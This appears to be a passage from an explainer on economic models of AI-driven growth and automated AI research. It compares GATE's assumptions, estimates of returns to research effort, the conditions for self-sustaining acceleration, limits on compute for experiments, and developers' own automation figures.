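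The frictions only partly close the gap between the model's investment and real investment. Making the planner underestimate research barely changes the model's 2025 investment, which suggests that most of the money goes into chips and data centers. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers investment from about 24 to 15 percent of world output, which is still far more than companies have spent.

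Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also list reasons why investors might hold back, including future regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and flaws they may see in the model. The gap alone does not show which explanation is right. But the forecasts for the first few years deserve little weight, because they depend on investment that did not happen. The limits in the table above do not depend on that investment, since they follow from the share of tasks AI can do, however long it takes to reach that share.

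Fradkin's test of another setting supports this distinction. The setting controls how much more training AI needs to go from automating its first new tasks to automating everything. When he lowered it from 55 to 40 percent of the distance between the starting point and full automation, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He thinks nobody has any real basis for choosing this setting. GATE's dates are therefore especially unreliable.

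### Can GATE compare deployment with research?

GATE leaves out most of what the research view is about. In the model, AI labor does no research, because the planner pays for research out of the world's output. Research also uses no computing power, so compute for experiments cannot become scarce.

More money also brings little extra progress. Under the default settings, doubling the budget for software research speeds up software progress by 10 percent, and a thousandfold increase speeds it up about 2.6-fold. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency more than halves the pace of further progress, and the model caps efficiency at 10,000 times its starting level.

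These assumptions rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion in the usual sense. Potlogea and Ho explain that in GATE, software efficiency could rise by several factors of ten in one year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000 percent that year. Because this limit follows from the model's assumptions, GATE's results cannot count against the research view.

The model also keeps general technology constant. AI can do the work of a laboratory assistant, but no discovery makes a factory more productive or creates a new medicine. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their growth figures too low. Because GATE leaves out these gains from research, it cannot test Erdil and Barnett's claim that ordinary work will produce more value than research. The simulations do show that deployment could be enough for very fast growth if AI took over tasks quickly.

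Other omissions make deployment look easier than it is. GATE lets AI software replace people in every task, including physical ones, without robots. Benzell thinks full automation would require replacing much of the world's equipment, and Fradkin compares this to electric cars, which are still far from replacing the existing fleet. GATE also doesn't model a shortage of training data. The paper cites evidence that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with the maximum gains from software and from letting AI work longer on hard tasks, full automation under the default settings needs a training run of about 10^30 actual operations, which is within that range.

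Golub's main concern is that ρ never changes. An AI system that handles routine tasks for experienced staff makes those staff more valuable, but a later system might supervise or replace them. A fixed ρ cannot represent that shift, which Golub thinks could significantly change the model's predictions. GATE also leaves out new kinds of work that people could move into, and such work might delay or prevent full automation.

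### What does GATE imply about who gains?

GATE has no companies, prices, wages or interest rates. One planner makes all the investments and a typical household consumes the results, so nobody in the model can gain at someone else's expense. This design is reasonable for studying total output, but it leaves out competition between developers.

Economists disagree about how competition would change the results. Benzell expects a race to waste computing power, because several developers would train similar models. He suggests dividing the growth model's training figures by five, for five leading companies, though this might delay progress by only a year. Fradkin thinks underinvestment is a bigger effect, because companies cannot keep most of the gains from a technology as general as AI. Golub notes that firms may overinvest early to secure a monopoly in markets where the winner takes nearly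 everything.

GATE's formula can still indicate what AI labor would earn in a competitive market, where each worker, human or digital, is paid what one more worker of the same kind would add to output. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks and has just enough digital workers to staff them as fully as people staff the rest. The number of digital workers then increases tenfold, while the share of tasks AI can do and the stock of capital stay the same.

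| Compared with an economy without AI | Just enough digital workers | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.26 times | 1.64 times |
| Average pay of human workers | 0.88 times | 1.50 times |
| AI's share of all labor income | 30% | 9% |
| AI's earnings, as a share of total labor income before AI | 38% | 14% |

The extra AI makes the world richer but cuts the earnings of AI labor by more than half. Digital workers become so abundant that an additional one is worth little, while people become more valuable because only they can do the other 70 percent of tasks. A company that controlled all the digital workers could earn more by supplying fewer of them. Competing companies would struggle to do the same, because each would gain by undercutting the others. Potlogea and Ho say sceptics worry that GATE overstates the growth of the digital workforce because it ignores market power, and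 this calculation shows why it might.

If AI can do every task, however, people have no work left that digital workers cannot do. A person then earns no more than a digital worker doing the same job, and almost all income goes to the owners of AI and other capital. On GATE's assumptions, the owners of AI could therefore gain much less from partial automation than from full automation.

It matters who those owners are. Golub objects to "labor accumulation", the paper's phrase for the growing number of digital workers. He argues that companies can switch those workers on and off, and that algorithms and specialised equipment are what really accumulate. Developers own much of the software, and compute holders own the chips. GATE combines software and chips in effective compute, so it cannot show how their owners would divide the income.

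Benzell adds that such a large shift of income from workers to owners would change how much the world saves, and thus how fast the loop runs, but GATE assumes a single household with fixed preferences. He would rather users set the saving rate directly, since government deficits and a state-led AI programme could also change it.

GATE, Epoch's model, is also poorly suited to questions of power. Once AI can do every task at the lowest running cost, further training has no value in the model, so the planner stops training. But better AI may matter most at that point in a contest between companies or states. GATE treats the world as one economy, so it cannot show one country becoming dependent on another.

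Some of Epoch AI's later modelling does separate countries. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Daniel Carey uses trade between industries to trace where chips go. He estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. According to the same overview, there are strong arguments that AI will transform the economy, but the precise effects and their timing are uncertain.

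## Is automated AI research strong enough to sustain itself?

GATE's equations rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion from the start, so testing the research view requires different models. Economists and AI researchers published several in 2025 and 2026, mainly to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-sustaining acceleration".

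### Why might fully automated research slow down?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

Suppose a developer's AI does all of its research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in about 70 percent of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, the next doubling takes about 50 percent longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

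Ideas have become harder to find in many fields. According to Chan and colleagues, steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required much more research labor over time. Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. But an AI workforce could grow unusually fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge this workforce 100-fold within months or years. The American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much.

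### How large is the return to research effort?

The *return to research effort*, written r, is the growth in software efficiency divided by the growth in the research effort that produced it. If a 10 percent increase in research effort raises efficiency by 15 percent, r is 1.5. With full automation and a fixed number of chips, each gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce by the same proportion. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant growth rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

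Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. If AI does all the research,

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β).

Here A is software efficiency and c is a constant. λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by one percent, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder. The return to research effort is λ / β.

The parameter values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Its central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times faster after about a year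 and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This calculation assumes that research is fully automated from the start and that nothing else holds it back. It also uses an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Tadepalli follows the more common assumption that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so λ is at most 1. The next table sets λ to 1 and keeps the 4.5 months.

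| Return to research effort | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 2 × 10^15-fold |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 2.5 years | 70,000-fold |
| 1.39 (average of the three areas) | 1.9 years | 3,700-fold |
| 1.89 (language models) | 1.2 years | 130-fold |

A return only slightly above 1 would not produce an explosion in practice, because software would first have to improve by an implausibly large amount. Even at the return estimated for computer vision, it would have to improve by more than the 10,000-fold maximum in GATE. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

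The estimates are also very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent ranges are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the remaining area. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, and Tadepalli lists its range for r as 1 to 4. He also lists a central estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and two co-authors.

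Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress they credit to software may have come from hardware. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements developers make after a model's main training run. Many mediocre researchers may also be unable to replace one genius, so more capable AI could help more than a count of AI researchers suggests. Economists have mostly checked these formulas against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

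### Is the research loop self-sustaining today?

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of it. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research gain × capability gain > 1.

The return to research is again growth in software efficiency divided by growth in research effort, but here effort includes computing power as well as people. The research gain is how much more research effort a developer gets when its AI becomes more capable. The capability gain is how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

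They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number, and fill in the three values as follows.

- **Return to research:** about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
- **Capability gain:** about 6.5. A tenfold improvement in software efficiency would add about 15 points to the index. They infer this from the effect of extra training compute, assuming that better software has the same effect.
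- **Research gain:** unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it must be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15.

Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The real gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to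 make the engineers almost 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes help only with tasks that people do. Research depends on computing power too, so total research effort probably grew even less. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain from each extra point to be rising. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

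The result also depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, some of which cover only a model's main training run, while others cover the whole training process. The next table keeps their other figures unchanged, including the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point | Product if the fourfold claim is true |
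|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

Anthropic's claimed gain would already be enough to sustain the loop if the highest estimate is right. That estimate is far above the others, but it shows how weak the evidence is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, because developers now use so much computing power to run AI programmers. That faster growth would lower the return.

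In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues' result is compatible with the estimates of r, although it looks much less favourable to the research view. Their figures imply that one percent more software efficiency currently raises research effort by about 0.56 percent. Chan and colleagues assume that full automation would increase this to a full one percent. Whether progress then accelerated would depend only on the return to research. Progress would continue at a constant rate if that return were 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, but would accelerate at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Whitfill also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so the difference does not reflect two opposing camps.

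### Must AI become both cheaper and more capable?

Tadepalli thinks a single measure of research effort leaves out an important distinction. The usual formula implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He divides AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work each unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

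In his model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to quickly become cheaper and to quickly learn new tasks. If AI becomes cheaper but doesn't learn new tasks, the tasks that only people can do hold research back, as they do in Jones's formula. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become cheaper, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the supply of AI labor does not grow.

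Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. He estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research labor has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He combines its growth with the lengths of METR's test tasks and removes the part that came from extra computing power, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

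Both returns are above 1, but each could easily be below it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which was true in 80 percent of simulations. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined. The estimates he uses of that speed range from about 9 percent a year, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, to more than threefold a year.

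His capability return may be too high. It implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software and research problems, so success on longer ones may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's job. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and never reaches full automation. He treats AI becoming better than the best people at choosing research directions as only an efficiency gain, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

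### How long does each round take?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit that most of these models leave out. AI improves in rounds, but the formulas in those models treat progress as continuous. Researchers have to design a change, train or adjust an AI model, and test it before the improved model can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

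In a simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The endless series of rounds adds up to four years, so the speed becomes infinite after that time. Ord proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can never become infinite, however large the gain in each round.

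Taken literally, Chan and colleagues' formula gives infinite progress after about 19 months, which nobody expects. Training time would become a problem before then. Once progress is ten times faster than today, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, but a major training run can take three months or more. To keep up, developers would need much shorter training runs, larger gains from each run, or improvements that don't require retraining the model. Chan and colleagues mention shorter runs and improvements without retraining as possible solutions, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

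Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a much faster but constant growth rate once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally level off. A developer could still gain a great deal during the fast period. He warns that a few months of rising growth rates would not show where the process was heading. If monthly growth in some measure of AI rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept climbing by the same amount, progress would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite.

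### Could AI get better only at AI research?

AI research could accelerate without making AI much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which make it valuable in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not include broad ones.

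Such a split would most likely arise because AI gets quick feedback on changes to a training program, but not on, for example, its advice to a company about a new product. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied heavily on answers a computer can check. Other work may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to extend to other easily checked areas, such as software development and games.

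They call the sharp line between the two a strong simplification. For instance, a system built to score well on narrow tests might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. Ord points out that even an infinite METR time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests. An AI system could achieve that and still be poor at creative work or at learning on the job.

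AI might accelerate only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to almost nothing, the total falls by no more than half. Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to cause "growth spurts" that end when AI runs out of easy improvements or reaches a part of the process that it cannot speed up.

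Erdil and Barnett's claim about economic value would mostly still hold if the acceleration were narrow, but a developer could still gain an advantage in cyberattack or codebreaking while its AI remained mediocre at most office jobs.

### What do the developers' own figures show?

Most evidence about how far AI has automated AI research comes from the companies trying to automate it. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. collect several of the companies' figures, along with a METR survey of technical workers.

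| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
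| How often AI beat human researchers at making research decisions | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute that ran AI for internal coding | 100-fold increase in six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI |
| How much more productive staff thought AI made them | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
| How much more productive technical workers thought AI made them | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR |

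These figures all point to rapid automation, but none measures how much it speeds up AI progress. Developers can produce far more code without making many more discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that the company now considers AI programmers worth far more computing power, but we can't tell how much they contribute without knowing the starting level. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, yet believed it had sped them up.

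Anthropic's 26 percent is the most useful of these numbers because it covers research and development as a whole. According to Tadepalli, the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has not published the categories or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result.

Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, automating that share of the work would not speed up research very much by itself. Suppose AI did that share at almost no cost and people did the rest unaided. With GATE's elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, Jones's formula gives a maximum speedup of about 2.2-fold. If research tasks could not substitute for each other at all, it would be about 1.35-fold. AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, so the total effect could be larger, but Anthropic's index does not measure that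 help.

The index also provides a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate of capability. At the pace he infers from METR's tests, the share of research that needs people would shrink by about 70 percent in six months. In Anthropic's index, the share that AI did not lead fell by only about a quarter over roughly the same time, from about 99 to 74 percent. If AI's abilities had grown at that slower pace, his capability return would be between 0.8 and 1 instead of 3.45, too low for an intelligence explosion. That range may be too low, because AI can probably do some research that Anthropic's staff have not yet handed over, and the share that AI leads may now be rising faster.

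Tests by the developers suggest that the remaining work is harder to automate. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have eight to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A narrow acceleration or a growth spurt would produce this pattern, but the weakness could also be temporary.

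Forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark's forecast is newer and he has more inside knowledge of the technology, though his company benefits from high expectations. But an AI system that can build its successor would not necessarily accelerate progress, since the next one might take longer to build.

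## How far does automated research depend on computing hardware, and who owns it?

A developer that automates its research still needs chips, both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas. Most estimates of r provide little information about the chips needed for testing. Tadepalli deliberately leaves shortages of experimental compute out of his model, so none of his simulated explosions could stall for that reason.

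If automated researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder, a developer could pull ahead using only the chips it already has. If they can't, the pace of research depends on how many chips the developer can get, and the owners of those chips can demand a share of the advantage.

### Why might experiments hold research back?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett write that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. But they argue that research also needs data from experiments, and that the two are complements, meaning that more effort is a poor substitute for missing data. If so, software progress could speed up only until compute ran short, and going further would require making and installing more chips. AI could help with that, but only after spreading through the chip industry and its suppliers.

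Their evidence includes a comparison with American manufacturing, where the elasticity is 0.7. They also note that, among the kinds of software they have studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. They add that engineers have automated parts of research for decades, with tools such as software libraries and laboratory equipment, without setting off an explosion.

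None of this is strong evidence. The way factories combine workers and machines may be a poor guide to how laboratories combine ideas and tests. The AI workforce also grew quickly, so the matching growth rates cannot show which input mattered. The point about past automation concerns how well one research task can replace another, not how well thinking can replace experiments. Erdil and Barnett themselves call the evidence low quality, and they conclude that an explosion is unlikely but don't rule it out.

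### How much could unlimited researchers add?

The formula for a laboratory's output gives the size of the limit. Suppose experimental compute has weight w and stays fixed while the number of researchers grows. If the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, the term for researchers eventually drops out, as automated tasks do in GATE, and research effort can rise at most by a factor of

(1 / w)^(σ / (1 − σ)).

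With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the limit is 2 to the power 2.33, or about five. Ten times as many researchers raise effort 2.4-fold, and a thousand times as many raise it 4.5-fold. Erdil and Barnett cite the 0.7 but give no weights, so the fivefold limit is only an illustration, and it changes a great deal with other values.

| Weight of experimental compute | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ = 0.7 | Limit if σ = 0.9 |
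|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3-fold | 13-fold | 20,000-fold |
| One half | 2-fold | 5-fold | 510-fold |
| Two thirds | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 38-fold |

If a developer spends its money where it helps most, the weight on experimental compute equals that compute's share of the research budget before automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If experiments accounted for all the rest, the weight would be two thirds, and an elasticity of 0.7 would limit the gain to 2.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.9 and equal weights, the limit is so high that developers might never reach it. Experiments are a serious obstacle only if the elasticity is well below 1.

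### Does a limit on effort stop progress?

With a fivefold limit, a developer can do up to five times as much research each month as before. Software can still become far more than five times as efficient, because the research continues month after month. However, the limit does prevent research from accelerating endlessly.

In the research loop, better software provides more AI researchers. With equal weights, a 1% increase in their number initially raises research effort by only 0.5%, and by less as the number grows. Progress would then accelerate only if the return to research effort were above 2, which is higher than each of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas of AI research. Even with a return of 3, the acceleration would end once software was about five times as efficient. This fits Erdil and Barnett's claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-only explosion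 before efficiency had improved tenfold.

A developer could still gain a temporary lead. Suppose it jumps straight to the fivefold limit but adds no hardware, while a rival automates nothing but triples its research effort every year by adding people and chips. Assume the return to research effort is 1 and five times the effort initially makes progress five times as fast.

| Time since automation | Software improvement with automation and fixed hardware | Software improvement with no automation and growing inputs |
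|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 12-fold | 9-fold |
| 3 years | 17-fold | 27-fold |

The automated developer stays ahead for about 2.4 years. It could do a lot in that time, but it would need more chips to keep its lead. Each extra chip would also add about ten times as much research at the limit as at the start, because one percent more experimental compute would raise research effort by a full percent instead of half a percent, and total effort would be five times as large. If two developers both reached the limit, the one with twice the experimental compute would do twice the research.

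### What do companies' past choices show?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from decisions at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A company that can easily substitute between staff and compute should shift heavily towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu tested how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 that covered headcount, pay, chip rental prices and training compute.

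Two versions of the analysis produced opposite results. The first counts all research compute equally. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, so an experiment uses more compute as those models grow.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting all research compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
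| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All observations, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, so they interpret −0.10 as roughly zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, whereas at 2.58 a developer could fairly easily replace experiments with more researchers.

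The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes if the analysis uses the falling price of compute, but complements if it uses the rising price of a near-frontier experiment.

Whitfill and Wu also work out that if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of people could set one off. They consider this fairly implausible.

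The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu based their research compute figures on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A different but constant ratio would not change the estimates. If the ratio changed over time, however, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments.

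The first version is also less robust than its main estimate suggests. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out values below 1, and the one in the last row of the table is below 1. Even so, an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights would allow research effort to rise more than 250-fold, so the practical conclusion would hardly change.

Chan and colleagues interpret Whitfill and Wu's study as evidence that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they say it is unclear whether they must. Whitfill and Wu have since co-written a paper with Cunningham and colleagues, in which they call the findings inconclusive because the data are poor and this question remains open.

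### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Researchers might find a better algorithm with small experiments, yet need a huge training run to benefit from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding other improvements from published research brought the total reduction to a factor of less than 100.

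They then trained models of several sizes and found that one improvement became more valuable with scale. This was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 8 or 29 times as efficient as the LSTM, depending on the performance they required. Extrapolating to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that it would be about 350 times as efficient.

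Another improvement that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scale, it cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two improvements make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the roughly 3,400-fold gain they can account for.

The study's largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models have. The exact gains are therefore uncertain, especially since few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But it gives good reason to doubt that an algorithm is equally useful at every scale.

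A competitor with fewer chips gains less from the same discovery, even if it copies the discovery immediately. This dependence on hardware adds to the doubt about whether estimates of r count gains from hardware as gains from software.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which fixed hardware would limit total progress as well as its pace. They suppose that capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100 and algorithm quality rises from 1 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Further improvements to the algorithms then add nothing until compute grows, however large the AI workforce making them.

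### Could AI researchers work around a shortage?

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If an experiment one thousandth the size of a frontier training run were as informative as a full-size one, a developer could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-off reduction in experiment size only raises the limit that hardware sets on research. AI would have to keep learning from ever smaller experiments to escape that limit altogether.

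Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published an early version of the rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Researchers later found that it gave too little weight to data, partly because the models tested had been too small. At those sizes, the old rule and its replacement are almost equally efficient, so the mistake wasted much computing power only at larger scale. An AI research team with few chips could make similar mistakes without discovering them.

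Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Developers therefore had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount. An AI workforce with no prospect of more chips would have that reason, as university laboratories do to some extent today. This argument is plausible and weakens the case for a hard ceiling, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist or how many experiments it would take to find them.

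### How do developers use their research compute?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The total comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors before the year ended, and Epoch had to guess how the company spread some of the cost over several years. The other 90 percent of the spending paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, though people often say it all went to experiments.

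Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), these runs took 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. The figures are based on documents both companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could skip much of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

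These figures show that developers value experiments and related work highly. They roughly indicate the weight of compute in the formula but not the elasticity of substitution, since a company might spend heavily on experiments under either of Whitfill and Wu's answers.

Running AI researchers also uses chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, because it cannot exceed 100 percent, so the increase mainly shows that AI programmers went from marginal to useful.

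The longer trend in how developers divide chips between running AI researchers and running experiments could reveal more about whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, developers should keep moving chips from experiments to AI researchers as those researchers become more efficient. If they are complements, the share used by AI researchers should eventually fall, with more chips going to experiments because those limit progress.

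A test by METR suggests that simply running AI research agents for longer has limits today. In the test, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's productivity also fell as they spent more, but much more slowly.

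Developers must also divide their chips between research and paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI gave R&D the larger share of its compute in 2024, then split it roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. Its R&D budget still grew, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis put its projected spending on R&D compute at about $9 billion for 2025.

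### Who owns the chips?

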